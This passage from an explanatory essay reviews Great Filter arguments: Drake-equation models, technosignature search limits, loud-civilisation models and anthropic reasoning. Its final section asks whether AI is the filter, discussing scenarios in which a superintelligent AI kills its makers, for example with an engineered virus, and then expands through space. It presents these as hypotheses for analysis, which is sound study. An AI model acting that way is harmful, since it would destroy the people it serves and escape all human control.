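Spahn and Teufl conclude that silence is the likely outcome if Earth's pace was typical. They call their input ranges arbitrary, and the medians are a poor guide to single cases because most combinations of inputs make contact either very unlikely or nearly certain. They also assume that the expected wait for life never exceeds 10 billion years, which excludes the longer waits that dominate the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues.

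Short-lived civilisations and weak signals can explain the lack of radio messages, but they do little to explain why nobody has settled the galaxy. Applied to 200 billion stars, the first scenario implies more than 20,000 civilisations in their Space Age at any moment. If each lasts 1,000 years, over 20 billion Space Ages would begin in a billion years, some of them on planets that had already had one. The future filter would need a strength of more than 10 for none of them to have led to a visible settlement of the galaxy.

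### The threshold of 1 in 10²⁴

Both of these models count civilisations that exist now. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, ask instead whether another technological species has ever arisen, however briefly it lasted. They take 2 × 10²² stars in the observable universe and 0.2 habitable-zone planets per star, or 4 × 10²¹ planets. If each planet has a chance p of ever producing a technological species, the expected number of such species is

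A = 4 × 10²¹ × p

Frank and Sullivan set A, the expected number of technological species in the history of the observable universe, to 0.01, so that only one rerun of cosmic history in a hundred would produce even one. This makes p, the chance that a habitable-zone planet produces such a species, 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴, which they call the "pessimism line". They argue that unless p is lower than this, we shouldn't expect humanity to be the only technological species that has ever existed.

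The line is a benchmark for judging opinions about p, not an estimate of p. Astronomers have measured the number of planets well enough to draw it, but the calculation doesn't show which side of it the true value lies on. The chance that another species has arisen increases gradually above the line, from about 1% just above it to 63% when p is 2.5 × 10⁻²² and 95% when p is about 7.5 × 10⁻²². In terms of filter strength, another species has almost certainly arisen somewhere if the past filter is below 21 orders of magnitude per habitable planet, and almost certainly has not if it is above 23.6. For the Milky Way alone, we would expect one species if p is 1 in 60 billion, a filter strength of 10.8.

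Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, set a lower limit on the expected number of civilisations by counting humanity as one observed success. They reject any theory that predicts fewer than 0.051 active civilisations in the observable universe, because the chance of even one would then be below 5%. Applying this limit to the inputs of Sandberg and colleagues lowers the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%, and in the galaxy from 48% to 32%. (They start from 26% rather than 38% apparently because they entered the spread of 50 orders of magnitude in powers of e, which reduces it to about 22.) The drop depends on the premise, which they admit is disputed, that our existence is evidence of how common civilisations are.

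Loud civilisations expand fast and visibly change the space they take. Their absence limits only the product of p and the chance that a technological species then becomes visible, as in Verendel and Häggström's version of the argument, so p itself could be high. Frank and Sullivan's line concerns a different quantity. It involves no search of the sky and includes species that died out without leaving a trace, whereas silence is evidence only about civilisations we would have noticed.

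### What searches have ruled out

| Where astronomers looked | What they would have noticed | Upper limit on how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Stars of types A to K within 326 light years | Steady broadband radio above 10⁹ watts per hertz | 1 in 6,700 |
| Stars within about 8,000 light years | A nearly constant narrowband transmitter of 5 × 10¹⁶ watts | 1 in 100,000 |
| Galaxies, in radio surveys | Artificial broadcasts as bright as a whole galaxy | 1 in a million |
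| About three million galaxies | Waste heat from a civilisation using a galaxy's worth of energy | About 1 in a million |

The first row comes from Croft's *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) and applies only to apparently single stars that are not known natural radio sources. Croft cites an estimate that Earth's combined radio leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, so a civilisation would have to leak 2.5 million times as much to reach this limit. The second row comes from *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025), which counts both a telescope's intended targets and the background stars in its field of view. A transmitter of the strength in that row, sending equally in all directions, would use about 2,500 times the power humanity consumes.

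*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) gives the third limit, and *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) describes the search behind the fourth. Any civilisation that uses starlight must eventually release that energy as heat, which should make its galaxy unusually bright in the infrared. If a search of M galaxies would have detected every such civilisation but finds none, the 95% upper limit on the fraction of galaxies that have one is 3/M, or one in a million for three million galaxies. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) applies this rule to such surveys.

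Smaller projects could easily escape notice. A partial Dyson sphere, a swarm of energy collectors around a star, would glow in the infrared, but *Project Hephaistos* (2026) explains that limits on these are weak because dust around young stars glows similarly. Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from natural processes, and that the search for artefacts in the solar system has hardly begun.

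Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much different kinds of silence should change their original probabilities.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Nobody within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

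Hearing nothing from nearby stars barely affects the estimate, because even a fairly crowded galaxy could have no civilisations within range. The lack of settlement affects it far more, because one early civilisation could have reached everywhere by now. But the last row assumes that settlement is possible and that we would recognise it. If there is an even chance that we would not notice settlers at all, the 85% falls to about 53%.

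In the settlement case of their model, taking the silence into account lowers the median share of habitable planets with life from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸ but leaves the median lifetime of a civilisation at about a million years. Sandberg and colleagues infer that the silence gives very little reason to expect an early end for humanity. This result follows from their starting ranges, which allowed 200 orders of magnitude for the origin of life but only 8 for a civilisation's lifetime and 2 for its chance of becoming detectable. An improbable origin of life could therefore explain almost any amount of silence. They accept that the conclusion could change if the past steps were uncertain by less than 7 orders of magnitude, or if the chance of becoming detectable were itself radically uncertain.

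The physicist Max Tegmark reaches a similar result from a much simpler starting point, a log-uniform prior for the distance between civilisations. Only six orders of magnitude separate the size of our galaxy from the size of the observable universe, and the prior extends beyond that without limit. He concludes that if nobody else lives in our galaxy, the nearest civilisation is probably too far away for us ever to see. But a prior with no upper limit practically guarantees this conclusion before any evidence is considered.

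### If expansion crosses between galaxies

The settlers in Hanson's original argument would go on to other galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would cross the 2.5 million light years to the Andromeda galaxy in 25 million years, under 0.2% of the age of the universe. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that such journeys may be physically feasible for any civilisation that can travel between stars. If so, the silence is evidence about billions of galaxies instead of one.

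Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how few launches it would take to fill the universe. Suppose that each galaxy starts an expansion at a rate λ, that there are n galaxies per unit of volume, and that every expansion spreads at speed u. In a simplified universe that does not itself expand, the expected number of expansions that could have reached a given galaxy after time T is about

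X = (π/3) × n × λ × u³ × T⁴

and the share of galaxies filled is 1 − e^(−X). Because the speed enters as a cube, expansions ten times as fast can be a thousand times rarer and still fill the same share.

Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of the universe and allows launches from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full today if one galaxy in a million, or one star in 10¹⁷, had ever launched an expansion. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion, or one star in 10²⁰, would be enough.

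Many authors have proposed reasons why expansion might stall, such as probes with a limited range or settlers who skip poor planets and leave large gaps. Kipping thinks these reasons apply less to self-copying machines, which would not need pleasant worlds. A harder problem for the argument is that we could not have evolved in a region that expansion had already transformed. However full the universe is, observers like us will be in one of the remaining gaps, so our existence alone does not show that the universe is mostly empty.

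An empty sky is good evidence against slow expansion but much weaker evidence against fast expansion, because we would have less time to see a fast-expanding civilisation before it reached us. If a civilisation a billion light years away expands at half the speed of light, its light reaches us after a billion years and its settlers after two billion, so we could see it for a billion years before they arrive. At 90% of the speed of light, that period shrinks to about 0.1 billion years.

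### Loud civilisations and our early date

Hanson, Martin and colleagues build a model on this selection effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They start with the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars will last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times as long, and in the hard-step model the chance that advanced life evolves rises steeply with the time available. Most advanced life should therefore appear around long-lived stars in the distant future. They calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

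One proposal is that loud civilisations impose a deadline. Once they fill the universe, no new civilisation can arise in untouched space, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have arrived early. In this model, the chance that a loud civilisation has begun in a given region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, provided no other has reached the region first. Each civilisation then expands at the same speed until it meets a neighbour.

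| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| n, how steeply the chance rises with time | The spacing of hard steps on Earth | 3 to 12, with 6 as a middle value |
| k, the timescale on which loud civilisations appear | Our own date, treated as a random draw from the dates when they begin | Birth rate known to within about a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion | No visible alien regions in our sky | Over half the speed of light |

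Our date counts as a data point even if humanity never becomes loud. The authors compare this to judging a strange planet's gravity by how high you could jump, which works even if you never jump. The speed estimate uses the selection effect described above. If loud civilisations expanded slowly, we should see many of them as huge patches in the sky. We see none, so under the model they are more likely to expand fast.

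If these estimates are right, loud civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues describe Earth as an event that happens roughly once per million galaxies.

Converting this to a filter strength requires the number of stars in an average galaxy. They use 10⁸, which gives one loud civilisation per 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ stars. That star count looks too low. Kipping's stellar density implies about 10¹⁰ stars per galaxy for the same number of galaxies, which agrees much better with the 2 × 10²² stars that Frank and Sullivan use. With 10¹⁰, the range is about one per 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁷ stars. Kipping needs fewer launches for the same speed because he assumes they occur at a constant rate from early on. In their model, by contrast,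 most civilisations begin late and have less time to spread, so it takes more of them to fill the same volume.

The model also implies that quiet civilisations are rare unless very few of them become loud. If one quiet civilisation in R gives rise to a loud one and n is 6, R must be above 10,000 before we should expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. R must be above 10 million before we should expect one to be active there now, assuming quiet civilisations last a million years. With the higher star count, both figures would be about a hundred times larger, because the Milky Way would then be a smaller multiple of the average galaxy. So anyone who thinks humanity has a good chance of spreading should not expect radio searches of the galaxy to succeed.

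### Objections to the loud-civilisation model

Hanson and colleagues use the date we appeared to set the model's timescale, so the model doesn't predict that date. The argument for the model is that we would otherwise be surprisingly early, a claim that depends on hard steps and on habitable planets around long-lived stars.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* challenges the idea that the steps were hard. If Earth's slowly changing surface determined when complex life could evolve, the chance of success need not keep rising as a high power of time, and our early arrival is much less surprising. Newer estimates of Earth's habitable future also suggest two or three hard steps instead of six, although the power for a whole galaxy can be higher than for a single planet. And if planets around small stars are unsuitable for complex life, we are not especially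 early, and no deadline is needed to explain our timing. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's, when it might also arise in other settings, such as ocean worlds. Nobody knows enough about those planets to settle the matter.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* questions the assumption that expansion is easy to see. Hanson and colleagues themselves consider that it might be hard to see. If settled regions look only slightly different from empty ones, we can no longer infer the speed of expansion from the sky, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders between them.

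*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that a mostly filled universe with an empty patch around us is in tension with the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. The tension seems mild, because if civilisations begin at random places, every large enough region would have a similar mix of full and empty space.

### How large the whole filter must be

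The table converts these results into the total strength of the filter per star, from lifeless matter to a loud civilisation.

| Situation | Total strength |
|---|---|
| Fast loud civilisations fill about half the universe (Hanson and colleagues) | 13 to 15.5, or 15 to 17.5 with the higher star count |
| Half the universe is full and launches began early (Kipping) | 17 at a tenth of the speed of light, 20 near the speed of light |
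| Civilisations take over their own galaxy but never leave it | At least about 17 |
| No loud civilisation has arisen in the observable universe | At least about 22 |

The third row combines the limit of one galaxy in a million with 10¹¹ stars in a large galaxy. That limit does not apply to the first two rows, because a civilisation that travels between galaxies at high speed would usually arrive soon after its light did. The total for loud civilisations is therefore at least about 13, with no upper bound, since the universe beyond our view could be empty too.

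If civilisations are quiet, a silent sky sets almost no minimum on the strength of the filter. Even if every star had produced a civilisation that transmitted for 1,000 years at some point in the past 5 billion years, only about one star in 5 million would have one transmitting now, which is well within the limits set by radio searches. The strength of the filter on the path to a quiet civilisation could therefore be anywhere from below 1 to above 22. At about 11, we would expect roughly one technological species in the history of a galaxy like ours, and at about 22, one in the history of the observable universe.

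The future filter is the gap between the quiet total and the loud total. For example, with a loud total of 17 and a past filter of 12, a civilisation like ours would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming loud.

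## What our own existence counts for as evidence

The absence of any sign of alien civilizations is consistent with a past filter of almost any strength, as long as the future filter is strong enough to account for the rest. Our own existence might narrow the range, but people who agree about every fossil date and telescope survey can still disagree about how to count it as evidence. How they count it can change an estimate of the past filter by many orders of magnitude.

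### Ten civilisations or ten billion

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two possible universes, one containing 10 civilisations like ours and the other 10 billion. Suppose that both have 10²² stars and seem equally likely at first. The past filter is then 21 orders of magnitude per star in the emptier universe and 12 in the fuller one.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers like us who would exist if it were true. If all civilisations have equal populations, a universe with a billion times as many civilisations as another gets a billion times as much weight.

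The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in a chosen group, called the reference class. Every civilisation in both universes resembles ours, so a randomly drawn observer would belong to a civilisation like ours in either one. The odds therefore stay even, and our existence is not evidence for one universe over the other.

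SSA and SIA also give different answers once an observer learns further details. Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, retells a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. Heads creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone wakes in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, that was certain after heads and had a 1 in 100 chance after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number cancels this exactly, so heads and tails are equally likely.

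The standard objection to SIA is the "presumptuous philosopher". In this scenario, physicists in 2100 are about to run a simple experiment to decide between two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that SIA practically guarantees an enormous or infinite universe without any astronomical evidence.

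One problem with SSA is that nobody knows which observers belong in the reference class. Another is that it leads to the doomsday argument. About 50 billion people have been born so far. If 100 billion people will ever live, the chance of being any particular one of them is 1 in 100 billion, and if 100 trillion will live, it is 1 in 100 trillion. Learning our place in the order of births therefore multiplies the odds of the shorter future over the longer one by a thousand. This seems almost as presumptuous as the philosopher's advice. SIA cancels the factor of a thousand, which is one reason people adopt it.

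### How SIA reverses the estimated rates

The rate study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues takes the probability that the evolutionary steps happened when they did on Earth and divides it by the chance that all the steps finish in time. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies by that same chance, because planets that are more likely to succeed produce more observers. The two operations cancel, leaving only the probability of Earth's dates.

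If a single step took 1 billion years in a window of 5 billion, then under the self-indication assumption (SIA) this evidence supports an expected time of a million billion years only about 1/370,000 as strongly as it supports the best-fitting value. Without SIA, it supports it about half as strongly. Eukaryotes appeared about 2 billion years after the first life. With the study's log-uniform prior, SIA leaves only a 2% probability that the expected time for this step exceeds 100 billion years.

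Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that the self-indication assumption (SIA) would reverse their result, making intelligence a likely outcome on planets like Earth. They reply that SIA would equally undermine any other scientific finding that implied fewer observers. That is a fair reason to distrust SIA, but their conclusion still depends on rejecting it, which is a philosophical choice that fossil evidence can't settle.

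### Grace's argument that the filter lies ahead

If SIA implies that the past filter is weak, a strong filter must lie ahead of us to explain the empty sky. Katja Grace drew this conclusion in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* (2010). She assumes that the whole filter must be strong because the sky is empty, that we don't know in advance where it lies, and that SIA is correct.

She imagines three equally likely worlds. Each has three planets on which life can pass through three stages, and humanity is at the middle stage. In every world, one planet reaches the last stage, but the filter comes at a different point in each.

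| Where the filter lies | Planets reaching the early stage | Planets reaching our stage | Planets reaching the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early stage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between the early stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If we count every stage, the worlds have populations of 3, 5 and 7, and SIA weights them in that ratio. Once we take into account that we are at the middle stage, the ratio becomes 1 to 1 to 3. With a realistic number of planets, the last number in that ratio would be enormous.

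The effect can outweigh almost any initial optimism. Suppose the whole filter is 22 orders of magnitude, and someone gives a one-in-a-billion chance that the future filter is 11 and is otherwise sure that it is 1. A future filter of 11 leaves 10¹⁰ times as many civilisations at our stage as a future filter of 1, so after applying SIA this person should favour 11 by about 10 to 1.

Hanson had embraced SIA because it blocks the doomsday argument. He accepted Grace's reasoning and wrote that he was "drastically" increasing his estimate of the risk to humanity's existence.

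SIA also affects how fast we should expect civilisations to expand. In an example Xu quotes from Olson and Ord, someone initially considers two maximum speeds equally likely, one-tenth and nine-tenths of the speed of light. At the lower speed, about a thousand times as many civilisations could have reached our stage by now, so SIA makes that speed 99.9% likely. The empty sky, however, suggests that loud civilisations, if there are any, expand fast.

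Rejecting SIA doesn't necessarily avoid Grace's conclusion. In her undergraduate thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace finds that SSA can also increase the expected danger. If the reference class includes our descendants, the doomsday argument applies, because a strong future filter would leave fewer of them and make people at our stage a larger share of the class. If the class contains only people at our stage, SSA doesn't give this result.

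### Replies to Grace

Stuart Armstrong replied in *SIA won't doom you* that the result depends on the prior. He takes two worlds with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations at our level as the other. If all four worlds start with a probability of 1/4, SIA raises the two with more civilisations to 1/3 and lowers the others to 1/6, so the probability of a late filter stays at 1/2.

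Grace answered in the comments that this works only if universes with an early filter are larger to begin with. Among universes of the same size, a late filter always leaves more civilisations at our stage. This seems right, since nobody has suggested why larger universes should have earlier filters.

Armstrong also pointed out that SIA favours some worlds with no filter. Life might have started slowly everywhere, so that the galaxy is now full of civilisations at about our level and none has had time to spread. He accepted that this was very unlikely and still expected SIA to increase the danger slightly.

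Another reply, from a reader of Armstrong's post, is that SIA favours infinite universes above all others, and an infinite universe has infinitely many civilisations at our stage whether they are common or rare. Counting observers then can't favour universes where such civilisations are common. The reader adds that the ordinary doomsday argument would then return, so the reply removes Grace's reason for pessimism but gives little comfort.

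The most damaging reply is to accept SIA and apply it to simulated observers too. Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, points out that Grace counts only observers who evolved naturally. A civilisation that settled whole galaxies might run computer simulations of its own past, containing people with experiences like ours. If these simulations produced a trillion times as many such people per galaxy as natural evolution does in Grace's late-filter world, SIA would favour the world with simulations by a trillion to one.

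The number of simulated people would be greatest if civilisations settled nearly everything within reach. Roughly one expanding civilisation per reachable region would be enough to do this, and under SIA the exact number above that would matter little. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore conclude that we are probably in a simulation, and should have no strong view about how often unsimulated civilisations fail.

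Xu doesn't endorse SIA, but sees no consistent way to accept its huge factors for the late filter while rejecting them for simulations. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a study of loud civilisations, likewise reports that SIA does not imply doom when the model includes simulations. So Grace's conclusion follows from her premises only if nearly all observers in our apparent position are natural.

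### Life on Earth as old evidence

Carter argues that life on Earth is not evidence of how easily life begins, because observers are certain to find life on their own planet. Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, objects that the same reasoning would make every known fact worthless as evidence.

Whitmire's simplest example is a coin that has landed heads three times. Before the tosses, a fair coin had a 1 in 8 chance of giving this result, while a two-headed coin was certain to. If the two kinds of coin seemed equally likely at first, the probability that this one is fair is now 1/9. One could say instead that the heads have already happened, so their probability is now 1 for either kind of coin and the result favors neither. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of old evidence, and one remedy is to judge the evidence as of before it existed. Whitmire applies this remedy to life on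 Earth by asking how likely life was before it arose.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, quantifies the argument. Like Carter, he assumes that two timescales with unrelated causes, here chemistry and the Sun, are unlikely to be similar. To illustrate this, he compares Earth's one-year orbit with the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides and finds that only 38 are between a tenth of a year and ten years.

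He therefore considers just two cases. If life typically starts much faster than the habitable period ends, its chance of starting on Earth was close to 1. If it typically takes much longer, the chance was some smaller number ε, which he puts below 1/10. With even odds at first, the probability of a fast start is

1 / (1 + ε)

which is above 0.91. The 2022 paper had reached a probability of about 1, but by mistakenly using the two cases as the prior probabilities, which assumed most of the answer. The later version corrects this.

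The figure of 0.91 is a minimum. If life had a one-in-a-million chance of arising on a planet like Earth, the same reasoning would favour the fast case by a million to one. SIA gives the same factor, since a million times as many planets would have life in the fast case. Whitmire mentions SIA as a separate and controversial argument for his conclusion, but someone who used both arguments would be counting the same evidence twice.

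The case of life is harder than the coin example because nobody could have seen a lifeless Earth, whereas whoever tossed the coin would have been there to see tails. Whitmire's closer analogy is a person's own conception. He supposes that couples have an 85% chance of conceiving each year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If half of couples use contraception, a person can be 99% sure that their parents did not.

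That is correct for a town where half the couples use contraception, because the couples who don't have 85 of every 86 babies. But a hypothesis about how easily life begins applies to every similar planet at once. A better comparison is between two possible towns, one where every couple uses contraception and one where none does. Both towns have babies, and SIA and SSA disagree about whether a baby should favour the town with more of them, so the analogy can't settle the question.

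### What conditioning on everything gives

Brewer and colleagues reach a much weaker conclusion with a method they call full indexical conditioning. They treat all of a reasoner's memories as evidence and also consider that the evidence could have belonged to another observer.

Suppose there are N sites where life could arise, such as habitable planets. At each one, life begins with probability θ, and observers then follow with probability φ. The reasoner is Alice, and any given observer has a tiny chance ε of matching her in every detail. If each successful site produces one observer, the chance that Alice exists somewhere is approximately

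N × θ × φ × ε

If this were the whole likelihood, Alice could learn a great deal from her own existence. With log-uniform priors for θ and φ, she should be 99.9% sure that life begins on more than one site in a thousand. Radford Neal's earlier method, full non-indexical conditioning, gives this result, which Brewer and colleagues reject as another case of the presumptuous philosopher.

They add the chance that, of all observers, Alice is the one whose evidence is under consideration. If M observers exist, that chance is 1/M. The chance that one of them is Alice is about ε × M, so the two together give

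(ε × M) × (1/M) = ε

provided M is at least 1. If there are no observers, the result is zero. Averaging over the possible values of M gives ε times the chance that at least one observer exists anywhere:

ε × [1 − (1 − θφ)ᴺ]

The factor ε is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels. The term in brackets stays close to 1 until θφ, the chance of observers per site, falls to about 1/N. Below that, the term shrinks in proportion to θφ.

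The next table compares the two approaches for 10²² sites. It applies Whitmire's rule to the whole path to observers to put both approaches on the same scale, although he uses the rule only for the origin of life.

| Chance of observers per site | Support under full indexical conditioning | Support if we judge one planet in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 10⁻² |
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
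| 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 in 10²² | 0.63 | 10⁻²² |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.01 | 10⁻²⁴ |

Under full indexical conditioning, our existence is evidence only against a past filter so strong that probably nobody would exist. With 10²² sites, that means a strength above about 22 per site. If the universe is much larger than the part we can see, there are more sites and this limit is higher.

The two positions differ in what they hold fixed. Whitmire starts with Earth before life begins and asks how likely life was to arise here. Brewer and colleagues allow the reasoner to be any observer on any planet. Their choice seems better, because we single out Earth only because we live here. If life had arisen on another planet, its inhabitants could have made Whitmire's argument about their own world.

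Baak and Snoek accept Whitmire's premise and apply it to the Drake equation, but they don't judge Earth alone. If n is the expected number of active civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is

1 − e⁻ⁿ

When the chance per site is small, this formula is the same as the one in brackets above, with n in place of Nθφ. Their limit therefore excludes only theories under which even one civilisation would be unlikely. They add that if the expected number of civilisations is exactly 1, then given that one exists, there is a 42% chance of at least one other.

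Full indexical conditioning has its own drawbacks. The factor 1/M comes from SSA and leads to the doomsday argument. Neal objected that the last person alive after a catastrophe would then have reason to think that few people had lived before. Brewer and colleagues accept this inference but point out that such a person would know far more about past populations from other sources.

They also argue that the choice of reference class makes no difference as long as the class is large enough and we ask about proportions instead of total numbers. Their argument is informal, and they leave the full theory to later work. If the class shrinks to Alice alone, the factor 1/M disappears and the presumptuous conclusion returns.

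### Why we orbit a yellow star

About three-quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, which are smaller, cooler and much longer-lived than the Sun. Many have Earth-sized planets at the right distance for liquid water. If these planets were as good for observers as Earth, a randomly chosen observer would probably live on one. That observer would also probably live in the distant future. Loud civilisations might explain why we appeared so early.

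In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) tests several explanations for our unusual place and time. He simulates a million stars with realistic masses and formation dates, and lets each one host observers starting three billion years after it forms. He then compares how well each explanation predicts an observer who lives now and orbits a star with the Sun's mass.

| Explanation | Support relative to the first row |
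|---|---|
| Stars below some mass never have observers | 1 |
| Planets stop producing observers long before their stars die | 1/33 |
| Something stops new observers from arising anywhere after a certain date | about 1/70 |
| Luck | 1/1,600 |

The middle two explanations account for why we appeared early, but not for why we orbit the kind of star we do. The third row includes the deadline that loud civilisations would impose. The fact that our star isn't a red dwarf therefore favours the explanation that we are early because red dwarfs are unsuitable over the explanation that we are early because of that deadline.

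If planets can produce observers for up to ten billion years after their stars form, Kipping finds with 95% confidence that stars less than 0.34 times the Sun's mass have no observers. That excludes about two-thirds of all stars. At 68% confidence, the limit rises to 0.74 times the Sun's mass. The result does not directly cover simple life, but Kipping thinks it would be somewhat contrived for simple life to be common around red dwarfs and never lead to observers.

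This argument depends on SSA or something like it. Suppose a million civilisations orbit yellow stars whether or not red dwarfs are habitable, and another 99 million orbit red dwarfs if they are. Under SSA, finding ourselves around a yellow star favours uninhabitable red dwarfs by 100 to 1. Under SIA, both cases contain the same number of observers in our position, so the odds don't change, just as the room number cancelled the advantage of tails.

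Kipping recognises that a preference for universes with more observers could overwhelm his result. He calls this preference a dogmatic prior because hardly any data could change it, and he leaves the choice of priors to philosophers.

Brewer and colleagues accept a milder version of the argument. The likelihood of finding ourselves around a yellow star is proportional to the share of all observers who live around such stars. Our location is therefore evidence against red dwarfs having a large majority of observers, but it is compatible with their having a comparable number. They also point out that this share counts individuals, so civilisations around yellow stars may be no more common than those around red dwarfs but have larger populations. And if the timing of life around yellow stars is no guide to its timing around red dwarfs, most life around red dwarfs could still lie far in the future.

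Physical evidence can test the conclusion without any of these rules. Red dwarfs can take up to a billion years to stabilize after they form. They also expose their planets to strong ultraviolet light and tend to strip away the planets' atmospheres. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope suggest that the two innermost planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 have no atmosphere. The results for a third planet, farther out, are inconclusive.

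Even if Kipping is right, red dwarfs explain little of the Great Filter, because excluding two-thirds of all stars adds only about 0.5 orders of magnitude to its strength.

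## Whether artificial intelligence would leave the sky silent

If the past steps were not hard enough to explain an empty sky, something must usually stop civilisations after they reach our stage. Artificial intelligence is a plausible candidate, because a civilisation will probably build very capable machines before it can travel between stars. But AI could be extremely dangerous to its builders without explaining why the sky is silent.

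### What a future filter has to do

A future filter has to stop nearly every civilisation. If a billion civilisations reached our stage and some disaster destroyed 99.9% of them, a million would remain to spread through space. In *Don’t fear the Filter*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) therefore doubts that nuclear war or global warming could be the filter. He accepts that hostile AI might be the filter in theory, but finds it hard to believe that it would destroy almost every advanced civilisation.

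The filter must also act before expansion begins, since a local disaster can't end a civilisation that has already settled many stars. And it must leave nothing behind that could expand instead, including machines that outlive their makers and surviving life that could evolve a new civilisation on the same planet.

### Garrett's proposal

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI ends technological civilisations before they settle other planets. He notes predictions that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. He expects other civilisations to face the same gap, during which a single disaster could kill everyone because they all live on one planet. Armed forces that let AI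 make decisions might accidentally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and release an engineered virus.

From this timing Garrett infers that a civilisation sends out radio signals for only about 100 to 200 years. He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors give about 0.1 suitable planets per year, and he sets the combined chance of life, intelligence and technology at 0.1, a value he calls highly optimistic. The number of civilisations transmitting in the galaxy at any time is then

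N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

which comes to one or two. Radio searches would probably miss so few.

The lifetime is an assumption about timing, based on only our own civilisation, which has neither settled another planet nor destroyed itself. The failure of radio searches doesn't confirm it. Garrett mentions that biologists favour much lower values for the chance of life, intelligence and technology. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10, civilisations could last 100,000 years and there would still be only about one at a time.

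As in Spahn and Teufl's first scenario, short lifetimes don't explain why nobody has settled the galaxy. Garrett's figures imply one new civilisation per century, or 50 million in the past five billion years. To leave the galaxy empty, AI would have to stop all but about 1 in 50 million, a filter strength of 7.7. A species with a second habitable world close by might well settle it before building advanced AI, and nearly all such species would have to fail too.

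### If the machines expand

Hanson made the main objection in passing, while listing what might lie ahead of us. He wrote that the disaster can't be a hostile superintelligence "because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis built an essay on this remark, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). An AI that kills its makers and then gathers resources across space is the kind of expanding civilisation that astronomers fail to see. If many planets had produced such AIs, we should see some of them, or they should already have reached us.

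Garrett concedes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilisations as further evidence that something stops progress within a few centuries. His proposal therefore works only if the machines perish too. A nuclear war might destroy both the machines and their makers, but a superintelligence that released a virus would survive.

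The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Let d be the share of civilisations that their own AI destroys, and s the share of those AIs that go on to expand visibly. If every other civilisation expands, the chance that a civilisation at our stage leads to a visible expansion is

q = (1 − d) + d × s

The table gives the resulting filter strengths.

| Civilisations that AI destroys | Destroying AIs that expand | Strength of the future filter |
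|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | 0 |
| 90% | None | 1 |
| All but 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| All but 1 in a million | None | 6 |

In the third row, AI destroys almost every civilisation, but it adds only two orders of magnitude to the filter because one in a hundred of those AIs spreads. For AI to supply the 7.7 orders that Garrett's figures require, fewer than 1 in 50 million civilisations could either survive or leave behind an AI that spreads.

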